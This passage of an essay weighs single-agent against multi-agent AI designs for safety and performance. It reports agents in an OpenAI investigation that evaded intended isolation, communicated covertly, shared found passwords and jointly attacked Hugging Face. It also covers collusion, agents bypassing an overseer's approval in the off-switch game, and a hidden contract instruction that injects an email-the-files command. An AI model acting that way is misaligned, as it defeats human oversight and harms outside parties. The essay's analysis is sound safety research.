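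### One agent to watch and stop

Tran and Kiela did not study safety, but a single agent also has advantages for control. People have one objective to specify and check. They don't have to work out what several sets of instructions will produce together, or whether one agent's idea of the goal has drifted from another's.

A single agent also leaves one chronological record. If it sends the supplier a clause it should have kept back, an investigator can read its context to see everything it had read by then. With five agents messaging one another, the investigator first has to work out which of them had read what, and when.

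A single agent also gives people one place to intervene. Suppose the buyer's lawyer decides halfway through to leave clause 14 alone. With a single agent, the lawyer can change one set of instructions or stop one process. In a group, the old instruction may already have reached the agent that sends email, and stopping the orchestrator may leave that agent running.

These advantages are limited. Having one agent makes harm easier to trace and stop, but it doesn't make harm less likely. The record may leave out the agent's real reasons, just as messages between agents may, and people can give the agent the wrong objective. A single agent also lacks the protection of having permissions divided among several agents, and once it can start copies of itself, people have a group to supervise again.

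### A single point of failure

A single mind is also a single point of failure. If the agent misreads the definition on page 3, the mistake will carry through to its advice on clause 14, its new draft and its email to the supplier. It can review its work, but its context will already contain the misreading.

Cognition's experience suggests a separate reviewer helps. According to Yan, a review agent finds an average of two bugs in each batch of changes that Devin writes, and about 58% of them are severe. It works best when it starts without the coding agent's context. Yan thinks this is partly because it has to work backwards from the code and may question instructions that the coding agent accepted, and partly because models reason better in a short context. He doesn't say how many of the reported bugs were false alarms, or how many the coding agent would have found if it had used the same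 number of tokens to review its own changes.

The reviewer starts with less information than the coding agent but still finds mistakes it missed. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits what an ideal reader could learn from a text, because real models miss information they have been given. When Chu and Shen gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries, it looked up the right one in only 22 of 25 cases, and it needed a reasoning allowance eight times as large to get all 25. Tran and Kiela's proof therefore shows that a single agent could do at least as well as a group, but not that it will.

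Adding agents can add points of failure. If three specialists are each right 95% of the time, their errors are independent and the answer depends on all three, the group is right only about 86% of the time. An orchestrator that misunderstands the task will mislead every agent it directs. A group is safer only if some member can catch another's mistakes, which doesn't require dividing the work. One agent can do the whole task while a second, with a fresh context and access to the original files, checks for mistakes.

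## The case that a group brings dangers none of its members has

People who hold this view think that testing agents one at a time cannot show that a group of them is safe, because some harms need more than one agent. A cartel needs at least two sellers, and a traffic jam can form even if every driver is careful. People therefore have to make the group itself safe, as well as its members.

### Three ways for a group to fail

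*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

**Miscoordination** happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together. In the previous section, one agent took "fees" to mean the fees the buyer has paid and another took it to mean all fees due. Suppose either meaning would suit the buyer if the contract used it throughout. Each cell below gives the payoff to the definitions agent, then to the agent on clause 14.

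| | Clause 14: fees paid | Clause 14: fees due |
|---|---|---|
| **Definitions: fees paid** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Definitions: fees due** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither agent can find the right meaning alone, because it depends on what the other one chooses. If they can talk, one can announce its choice and the other can follow, and neither has any reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating. It may persist where agents must act in a split second, or where they don't notice that they need to agree on something, such as what "fees" means.

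**Conflict** happens when agents with different goals end up with a result they could have improved for at least one of them without making any worse off. This definition covers overfishing as well as war.

Suppose two companies buy from the same supplier, and each has an agent that watches the supplier's website for price cuts. An agent can check the site hourly or constantly. Constant checking earns the agent's company an extra $3 a day, but it slows the site, which costs each company $2 a day in delays.

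| | B checks hourly | B checks constantly |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks hourly** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A checks constantly** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Whatever B does, A's company is $1 better off if A checks constantly, and the same is true for B. Two loyal agents will therefore both check constantly, and each company will lose $1 a day. With ten companies, an agent still gains its company $1 by switching to constant checking, but if all ten do it, each company loses $17. In general, if constant checking earns a company b and costs each of n companies c, the trap exists whenever

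c < b < nc

Neither agent has disobeyed anyone or made a mistake. As Hammond and colleagues point out, aligning each agent with its own user doesn't prevent conflict if the users' interests differ. More capable agents might just discover the benefits of constant checking sooner, though they might also be better at negotiating a limit on it and monitoring that limit.

A single agent working for both companies would check hourly. But the trap comes from the companies' separate interests, which they would have however they built their agents. The trap is therefore a weak reason for a company to prefer a single agent for its own work, unless the company would otherwise give its agents separate targets.

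**Collusion** is cooperation where people wanted competition. Suppose two suppliers' agents each set a price, and the table shows the suppliers' profits.

| | B prices low | B prices high |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices low** | 5, 5 | 10, 1 |
| **A prices high** | 1, 10 | 8, 8 |

This game has the same structure as the website game. Each agent does better with a low price whatever the other does, yet both would prefer two high prices to two low ones. But here buyers benefit when the agents fail to cooperate.

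If the agents meet only once, both will price low. If they keep meeting, each can keep its price high for as long as the other does. Let δ be the chance of another round after each one, and suppose that a single price cut ends the arrangement for good. Keeping the price high then pays if

8/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ)

which is true whenever δ is at least 0.4. The agents don't need to exchange any messages to reach this outcome.

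Collusion matters for safety because many proposals for safer AI need agents to oppose one another. Drexler's model, for example, needs critics that don't collude with the drafters. A single agent avoids this danger only because it has no critic to collude with.

Preventing one of these failures can make another more likely. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that agents trained to defer to a group may collude more readily. Agents trained to resist one another's influence may persist in their own tasks and become harder to correct.

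### Conditions that make failure more likely

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The factors overlap, and the list may not be complete.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | An agent knows something that others don't, so they misjudge the situation or it deceives them |
| Network effects | A small change to one agent or connection changes how the whole group behaves |
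| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours agents with harmful habits |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep adapting to one another, and small changes grow into large ones |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, so they miss deals that would help everyone |
| Emergent agency | Harmless agents together gain an ability or a goal that none of them has alone |
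| Multi-agent security | Attackers find new weaknesses, or divide an attack among many agents |

A group of agents can cause harm even if none of them is pursuing a bad goal. Suppose one bookseller's agent always charges 1% less than a rival, and the rival's agent always charges 30% more than the first. Either rule would be reasonable if the other seller's price stayed fixed. Together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.3, or 1.287, in every round, so after ten rounds the book costs more than twelve times as much. Testing each agent against a fixed price would not reveal the problem.

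### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

A property is compositional if a group must have it whenever every member has it. Some safety properties are compositional. For example, if only the agents can delete records and none of them ever does, the group never deletes a record.

Other properties fail because the harm takes several steps that different agents can perform. Suppose one agent can read the buyer's confidential files but can't send email, and another can send email but can't read the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but they can do it together if they can message each other. Limits on totals fail even more simply, since ten agents that each stay within a $100 limit can together overspend a shared $500 budget.

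The number of situations to test also grows quickly as agents are added. If each of two agents can be in 1,000 different states, testing them separately covers 2,000 cases, but the pair has up to a million combinations of states. Most of these may be harmless or never occur, but separate tests can't show which ones matter.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that agents which are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. But most of their paper is about single agents. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can decide this, but doing so can take an impractical amount of computation. These are worst-case results, and many real agents may be easier to check. Still, the results mean that choosing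 a single agent wouldn't make safety provable in general.

Developers can monitor agents, filter their requests and steer their behaviour, but according to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), none of these techniques certifies a system of several agents.

### Corrigible agents, incorrigible group

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of agents may not be corrigible even when each agent is.

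The argument starts from a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a single agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The action is worth u to the person, which may be negative. The person knows u, but the agent is unsure of it. Switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the person either approves the action or turns the agent off. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to turn out at least as well as either alternative. An agent that believes the person never makes mistakes is always corrigible, because waiting screens out harmful actions without blocking good ones.

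Agrawal and colleagues assume that the person sometimes chooses badly, and more often when a number β is larger. If the agent's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

An agent defers to the person when it is unsure and trusts its own judgement more when it is confident. If σ and β are both 1, the agent is corrigible when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

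Suppose there are two agents and one overseer. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when the other agent is switched off. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices where neither agent would gain by changing only its own. By their definition, the group is corrigible if both agents waiting is a Nash equilibrium, and if in every equilibrium each agent likes waiting at least as much as its other options.

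In their example, a company is considering two advertising campaigns. Each agent controls one campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the company earns 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Both agents want the company to profit, but each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 alone and the other to lose 0.48. With σ and β both 1, they expect these results:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
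|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other agent is off, each prefers to wait, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching without approval. But if agent 2 launches and agent 1 waits, the manager may run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1 can prevent this by launching too. Agent 2 reasons the same way, so the only equilibrium is that both launch without approval. Each then expects a worse result than if both had waited.

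The problem doesn't depend on the narrow gap between 0.49 and 0.48, which makes the example look contrived. Suppose each agent expects m from its own campaign and −m from the other agent's. Under Agrawal and colleagues' formula, both agents launching is an equilibrium whenever m is above 0.3, although each agent is individually corrigible for m up to 0.5.

The general result depends on what an agent's action adds once the other agent has acted. If f(u₁, u₂) is the value when both act, agent 1 adds

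z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

Agent 1 will wait while agent 2 acts only if agent 1's beliefs about z pass the test for a single agent. If the two values simply add up, z equals u₁, and individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group, whatever its size. But if acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action expects to add 0.55. That is above the limit of 0.5, so the agent no longer waits. Agrawal and colleagues report that failures like this are the norm for the other ways of combining values they checked, though they plot only one.

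The model makes several strong assumptions. The agents choose at the same moment, can't communicate, and answer to the same overseer. They know each other's beliefs, which never change. They can act without approval. If the software allowed only the manager to launch a campaign, neither agent could pre-empt the other. Agrawal and colleagues think that communication or taking turns could make the problem better or worse.

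In an earlier version, Agrawal and colleagues gave a simpler example in which two countries' AI systems respond to a cyber crisis. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for approval and 3 if both act immediately. Both outcomes are equilibria, so systems that would each wait if alone may act if each expects the other to. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had already studied corrigibility with several agents, but only in narrower cases.

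Single agents aren't reliably corrigible either. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that the favourable result for one agent can fail if the game is repeated, the person is irrational or giving feedback is a burden. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), however, proposes a design that limits the probability of a safety violation even when an agent creates further agents. That might help with an orchestrator and its subagents, but wouldn't obviously help when agents from different companies interact.

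### General intelligence as a patchwork

A group of agents could become generally intelligent before any single agent does. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis in *Distributional AGI Safety*. By AGI they mean a system that can do any task people routinely do. They think this ability might first appear across a network of agents that each lack some of the necessary skills but can pass work to one another.

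They give the example of a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs code to analyse trends. An orchestrator hands out these jobs and writes the report, which none of the agents could have produced alone.

Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow for economic reasons. The best general model costs too much for most tasks, so companies use cheaper specialised agents where they are good enough. Shared protocols then make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but it could grow very quickly if the cost falls almost to zero.

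A group of agents could gain abilities that none of its members has without anyone intending it. Skills might accumulate gradually, or a better orchestrator might suddenly make existing agents much more useful together. Such a group might have no developer and no release date, so it might not be tested in advance the way a single new model can be. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve a wide range of problems beyond any member's ability, and for clusters of agents that form lasting, heavily used connections.

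This is close to the collection of services that Drexler thought could be safer than one general agent. Tomašev and colleagues worry that general ability might arise from such a collection while people are still testing only the individual services.

The hypothesis depends on agents remaining specialised, and the financial example doesn't show that they will. One agent with a search tool, a document reader and permission to run code could write the same report. Using a cheaper specialist is worthwhile only if it saves more than the handover costs. Today's largest groups also consist mostly of copies of one general model. A patchwork could still arise if agents with the same skills have different data, accounts and permissions.

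### How far human institutions are a guide

Human groups have all these problems too. Drivers have to agree on a side of the road, fishing crews deplete stocks they would all like to preserve, and companies fix prices. Governments manage these problems with road rules, quotas, competition law and courts, which often work well enough. They don't require proof that every employee is harmless before a company can form. So someone can accept all of the theory above and still think that groups of AI agents are manageable.

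Groups of AI agents should in some ways be easier to manage than groups of people. Hammond and colleagues point out that members of a sports team rarely want exactly the same thing, because each may also want to score the winning point, whereas a designer can give several agents an identical goal. A designer can also record every message and rerun the group to find what went wrong, which a court cannot do with a company.

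The comparison is weaker on deterrence. A manager who joins a cartel risks a fine, prison and a ruined career, while an agent that runs for an hour may have no money, future or reputation to protect. Courts can punish its owner instead, but when agents from many owners contribute to a harm, it may be hard to establish who was responsible.

Human institutions also benefit from the difficulty of organising people. A large conspiracy needs many people to agree, and any of them might refuse or report it. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI agents can exchange information very quickly, may be copies of one model, and can work under a coordinator that deals with every member directly. These features make a group more capable, but they would also help it break the limits set for it. Copies of one model might all make the same bad decision, leaving no dissenter to report it.

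People also had generations to develop their institutions, often by learning from disasters. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if connecting agents becomes almost free, their networks could grow in complexity faster than people can build safeguards.

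## The case that the number of minds is the wrong thing to count

The three positions so far all depend on being able to tell one mind from several. Those who hold a fourth view think the question of how many minds a system has often has no answer. A hundred agents may behave like a single mind, and one agent's reasoning may read like an argument among five people. They would rather ask what the parts of a system share.

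### Where one AI ends

Donald Hobson raised this objection in his comment on Ngo's essay. He doubted that the line between one AI and several "carves reality at the joints", or marks a real division in the world. He compared it to the line between planets and other objects. Some objects clearly fall on one side or the other, but to classify an icy lump in between, astronomers have to decide whether being round or having a nearly circular orbit matters.

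His hard case was a proposed training method called iterated distillation and amplification. A person answers questions with help from many copies of an AI assistant, and developers train a new network to imitate the whole team. Copies of that network then become the assistants in the next round. The result is a single network, but if every imitation were perfect, it would answer the way an enormous number of people consulting one another would.

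Hobson suggested two ways to make the line between one AI and several clearer. We could count AIs as separate if they have different ultimate goals, so that one might, for example, act at random to stop another from predicting it. Or we could count two sets of computers as separate AIs if both would go on pursuing goals after every cable between them was cut. These tests can give different counts, since a hundred copies of a model that review contracts for the same buyer are one AI by the first test and a hundred by the second.

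In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) develop the first test for use in law. They imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, after which some agent breaks into a defence contractor's network. They argue that a penalty deters an agent only if it damages that agent's goals, so the law should count agents by their goals.

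They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. People always blame Anna, whichever twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and only punishing both will work. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

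Copies of a model can fall into either case. If each has to pass its own test, they have different goals even though their instructions are identical. If they only want somebody to find the bug, they have the same goal. Counting by goals explains why the number matters, but the number is hard to find because nobody can yet read an agent's goals from its network. Arbel and colleagues also acknowledge that two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

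### Copies that decide alike

Copies share training and dispositions, so they may make the same choice without exchanging a word. This can change the outcome of the website game in the previous section, where each of two companies' agents did better by checking a supplier's site constantly rather than hourly, whatever the other did. Suppose both agents run on one model, and each thinks there is a probability q that the other will choose as it does. The agent then expects these daily payoffs for its company:

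hourly: −2(1 − q)

constantly: −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q

Hourly checking is better if q is above 0.75, so agents that are similar enough can escape the trap. The price game has the same threshold. Above it, two suppliers' agents would both price high even if they met only once, so buyers would pay more because of the same similarity that saves the companies money in the other game.

Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason this way, because its choice doesn't cause the other agent's choice. Copies that don't reason this way may still make the same choice out of habit, but that choice could just as easily be to check constantly.

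OpenAI's agents showed some of this similarity in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, about 95% of which ran on a single model. Some found a way to exchange messages. About five hours later another agent, unaware of this, set up a second message board, which became the main one. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack on Hugging Face took part in the attack.

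But many of these agents also faced the same problem with the same tools, because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. Agents running on different models might have found the same solutions. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the similarity came from the shared model.

### What the agents called themselves

Press accounts such as Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) call these agents a swarm. Some of the agents also used the word in their reasoning and in messages to one another, according to the essay *When Models Identify as a Swarm*. Its author thinks this matters because Douglas and colleagues found in *The Artificial Self* that a language model may identify with its network, its persona or just the current running copy. An unrelated conversation can change which of these it identifies with, which affects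 its behaviour.

The author suggests that the swarm identity could have spread through the message board. An agent that reads messages addressed to a swarm may start to see itself as a member and write similar messages, which then influence the next reader. Members might also become more willing to imitate one another and put the group's interests first.

A commenter on the essay suggested a simpler explanation: the agents were trading favours. In one snippet, an agent notes that helping a peer won't benefit its own task but that the group may find a method everyone can use. But Wijk and colleagues also describe agents near the end of their budgets that ran experiments whose results could help only others, and an agent about to stop can't receive a favour in return. Some volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, though, so they had little to lose by helping.

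The author had only a few snippets from an OpenAI presentation, which don't show how often the agents used the word "swarm" or whether those that used it were more willing to sacrifice their own tasks. An agent may also call a group a swarm without feeling any loyalty to it, as journalists do.

### Many voices in one model

The fourth view also holds that a single model can contain many voices. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, looked for these voices in the text that models write before answering. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models, including a counterpart to each reasoning model built on the same base network. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check each text for questions and answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between views, and reconciliation of those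 views. After adjustment for length, R1's texts contained questions and answers 35 percentage points more often than those of its chat counterpart, and changes of perspective 21 points more often.

The judge also divided each text among imagined speakers. When R1 rewrote a sentence, the judge found seven speakers, including one that proposed alternatives and one that objected to added ideas. To test these divisions, Kim, Lai and colleagues gave the judge transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. From the results, they estimate that the judge assigns about 73% of words to the right speaker in texts with as many speakers as it found in the models' reasoning.

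The researchers then examined an eight-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate R1. They found a feature, a pattern of activity inside the network, that appears with exclamations such as "Oh!" in conversation. Strengthening this feature raised the share of problems the model solved in Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing it lowered the share to 23.8%. Strengthening the feature also led the model to produce more questions and more conflict between perspectives.

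This is good evidence that the feature affects accuracy, but much weaker evidence that a society of voices does. Randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy only about four percentage points more than other randomly chosen features. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results about six more times per problem, and a single voice could do that checking just as well. In the paper's statistical analysis, checking and similar habits explain only about a fifth of the gain, but the rest could come from anything that wasn't measured.

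In another experiment, Kim, Lai and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on Countdown and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. As the model improved, its reasoning contained more self-questioning and self-contradiction. A version first trained on dialogues reached 38% accuracy after 40 training steps, compared with 28% for one first trained on monologues. The models in these experiments were small and the tasks simple. The researchers decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

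Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, checked whether roles in the text match activity inside the network. They extracted a pattern of activity for each of eight roles, such as planner and verifier, in four models. They then ranked the patterns by strength in each paragraph and compared the ranking with the role the text seemed to play. In two of the four models, always ranking the roles by how common they were would have worked better. Random patterns were also about as good as the eight roles at predicting whether an answer was correct. Strengthening or weakening particular roles in particular paragraphs improved three models by 0.8 to 4.4 points, but cut the fourth model's accuracy from 53.0% to 38.5%. The results are a reason to doubt that a voice in the text is a separate part of the network, although these eight roles aren't the voices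 that Kim, Lai and colleagues' judge identified.

Even if the voices within a single model are real, a designer can't treat them as separate agents. For example, the designer can't give a buyer's confidential files to the voice that checks a draft and keep them from the voice that writes the email.

### Five questions to ask instead

Instead of counting minds, a designer can ask whether the parts of a system share weights (the numbers that training sets in a network), a context, a reward and permissions, and how much they can communicate. The table gives typical answers to these five questions for three systems.

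| | One model debating itself in one context | A hundred copies with a message board | Three companies' models with separate permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared weights** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Shared context** | Yes | Only what they post | Only what they send |
| **Shared reward** | Yes | Yes if the designer scores the group, no if each has its own task | Usually not |
| **Shared permissions** | Yes | Usually | No |
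| **Communication** | Every voice sees everything | As much as the board can carry | As much as the designer allows |

The hundred copies differ more from the single model in number of agents, but the three companies' models differ more from it on these five questions.

Each answer also helps predict a different kind of failure. Parts with the same weights are more likely to make the same mistakes, and parts with the same context can all be misled by the same text. A shared reward removes one source of conflict, but it can remove a critic's reason to object. Permissions limit the damage one part can do. Communication can make the parts less separate than the other answers suggest.

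Suppose someone hides an instruction in the supply contract telling any AI that reads it to email the buyer's files to a rival. In the debate, every voice sees the instruction, and the model behind them has permission to send email. Among the hundred copies, only a few may read that page, but an instruction that fools one copy will probably fool the others, and those few can pass it on in a post. With the three companies' models, the instruction may fool the one that reads contracts, but a different model handles email, and it has different training and hasn't seen the page.

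### What separation changes when the weights are identical

Shared weights are not enough to make copies one mind, because copies can have more trouble coordinating than a single agent does. OpenAI's agents had a lot of trouble with this. For example, the agent that founded the main message board had to send its notes to a newer agent with the same task, because the newer agent couldn't know what the first had already tried.

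Each agent also had a stake in its own task. One promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and the first agent seems to have gone ahead. A third had proposed a different risky experiment, which others then ran. That agent cancelled its own version just before submitting its work, because it estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of harming its task.

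The agents couldn't be sure who had written a message. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues found at least 19 agents that had published keys by the end of 13 July, and 429 signed messages. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and warn that those agents may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. Still, separate contexts and tasks clearly gave near-identical agents different knowledge and interests, which is much of what people mean when they call agents separate.

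Permissions can limit what agents do whether or not they share weights. But two agents with different permissions can do together what neither can do alone, as in the previous section's example of the leaked file, and copies with the same dispositions may well agree to one another's requests. Agents can also share their access. One of OpenAI's agents found working passwords for Hugging Face accounts and posted them for the others.

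OpenAI had intended these agents not to communicate, so the answer to the fifth question should have been "none". But within three days of the first message on the main board, hundreds of agents were working on the same attack. The five questions are therefore useful only if the designer also checks the answers while the system is running.

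## Whether dividing the work gains more than it costs

Dividing a task always adds overhead, because agents have to send messages, wait for one another and sometimes repeat work. In experiments, whether the gains outweigh this overhead has depended much more on the task than on the number of agents.

### Five arrangements on six sets of tasks

Kim and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They tested a single agent and the independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid groups on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The current version of their study covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, up from 180 in earlier versions. All had the same tools, task instructions and total budget of steps.

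The table shows the single agent's average success rate on each set and how much higher or lower the best and worst kinds of group scored relative to that rate.

| Task set | What the agents do | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analyse companies | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find facts across many web pages | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
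| WorkBench | Carry out common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Craft items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On the finance tasks, centralised groups succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the single agent. On PlanCraft, independent groups succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% for the single agent. The average change over all the groups and task sets was −0.3%, so having several agents is not in itself a reason to expect a system to do better or worse.

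The agents' records suggest why the results differ so much. In one PlanCraft task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a diorite wall, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall, all in three turns. A centralised group gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were pointless, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The finance tasks divided more naturally. One agent could follow the news and regulation, another could read a company's official filings, and a third could assess the effect on its operations. The single agent had to go through these sources one at a time and covered less.

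Independent groups did worst on five of the six sets, but they took no vote, so this is not evidence against voting.

The comparison may also have favoured the groups. Kim and colleagues say they matched every arrangement at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But they also report that the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as the centralised group, although the two succeeded almost equally often. Both can be true only if the group used about three times as many tokens in total, perhaps because the match left out some of the messages. Some of the 80.8% gain may therefore come from extra computation. Extra computation didn't prevent the losses on PlanCraft, which makes them more striking.

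### How good the single agent already is

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents helped less when the single agent was already good at the task. In their statistical model, the benefit disappears once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This makes sense because a better agent leaves fewer failures for a group to fix, but the group still has to coordinate. The pattern is also partly arithmetic, since an agent that succeeds 34.9% of the time could improve its success rate by up to 187%, while one that succeeds 62.9% of the time could improve it by at most 59%.

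Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but their own checks support a weaker claim. The 260 configurations come from only six sets of tasks, so they provide far fewer than 260 independent pieces of evidence. After accounting for this, they still found that tasks that are easier for a single agent are generally easier for groups too. But they could no longer firmly establish that extra agents help less as the single agent improves, which the threshold requires. Six sets are also too few to tell whether extra agents help because a task is hard for a single agent or because it is easy to divide, since the finance tasks were both and PlanCraft was neither.

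Kim and colleagues later added two task sets, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The threshold correctly predicted whether a group would help in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set. However, the agents' success rates were each measured on only 20 tasks, so they are uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way.

Newer models working alone score well above 45% on the web-search test BrowseComp, and groups of them score higher still. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 83.7% for a single agent and 86.6% for a group. For the later Claude Mythos 5, a table in R&D World (2026) lists 88.0% and 93.3%, which means the group failed on 6.7% of the questions and the single agent on 12%. The groups may have done better simply by using more tokens, as Anthropic's earlier research system probably did. Even so, a single agent's success rate above 45% isn't enough reason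 to rule out a group.

### What the error figures measure

In the same study, Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised groups 7.8 times, hybrids 5.1 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that an independent group fails 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agent already failed on about half the tasks.

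The figure is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. The number of failed tasks grew far less, to about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. The independent groups, for example, failed on 63.0% of tasks on average and the single agent on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18.

Even as a measure of extra work, the 17.2 is hard to interpret. Members of an independent group don't coordinate, and Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures in these groups when they sorted errors by type. They attribute the high figure to nobody catching a member's mistakes before they reach the final report, as an orchestrator sometimes can. That is plausible, but the amplification figure had no significant effect of its own on success in their statistical model.

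The statistical model predicts success only modestly. On configurations left out of the fitting, it accounts for 37.3% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so detailed measures of messages, overhead and errors added very little.

The model is better at ranking arrangements. It picked the best of the five for 87% of the configurations left out, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those configurations came from the same six sets of tasks as the rest. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole set, the model predicted success rates on it poorly. A designer with a new kind of task can use the study for ideas about what matters, but not to calculate how well an arrangement will perform.

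### When the facts start out in different places

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how much coordination hurts performance. They used 32 kinds of puzzle, nearly all of which a single agent with all the facts can usually solve. They split each puzzle between two copies of a model so that neither could solve it alone. In a maze, for example, each agent sees only about half of the squares, and together they must find a route from start to goal.

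The researchers ran 11 models this way. They also gave some single agents both halves of the puzzle, unmerged, to see whether combining two partial views was difficult in itself. A perfect score is 1.

| Kind of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents, one half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
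| Constraints, such as timetables | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

On average, the pairs scored 28% lower than the single agent. When one agent had to combine the halves itself, it kept at least 93% of its score on each kind of puzzle, so most of the pairs' loss came from the conversation between the two agents.

Tran and Kiela's proof concerns information that messages leave out, but here each agent had room to copy its entire half of the puzzle into a message, and the pairs still did worse. In one case, an agent confused the rows and columns of a street map and reported walls that didn't exist. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, so the pair agreed on a route that took them into account. In another, two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first move through a maze and then declared the task finished.

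Sun and colleagues added four instructions to the agents' prompts: give a source for every fact, ask the partner a specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and rework the partner's answer before accepting it. This recovered about 38% of the loss without retraining, so a good part of the problem was how the agents talked to each other.

More capable models lost less when the work was split. The weakest lost about half their single-agent score, while two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, or two of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, slightly outperformed a single copy on the constraint puzzles. The puzzles are also small enough to fit easily in one context, so nobody would have a practical reason to split them. The results are most relevant where the facts can't be in one place, as when two companies' agents must work together without seeing each other's files.

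Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar test in which four agents discuss two options, such as two investments, and then vote. The facts that all four know favour the worse option, but other facts, each known to only one agent, should lead the group to the better one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running Anthropic's other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

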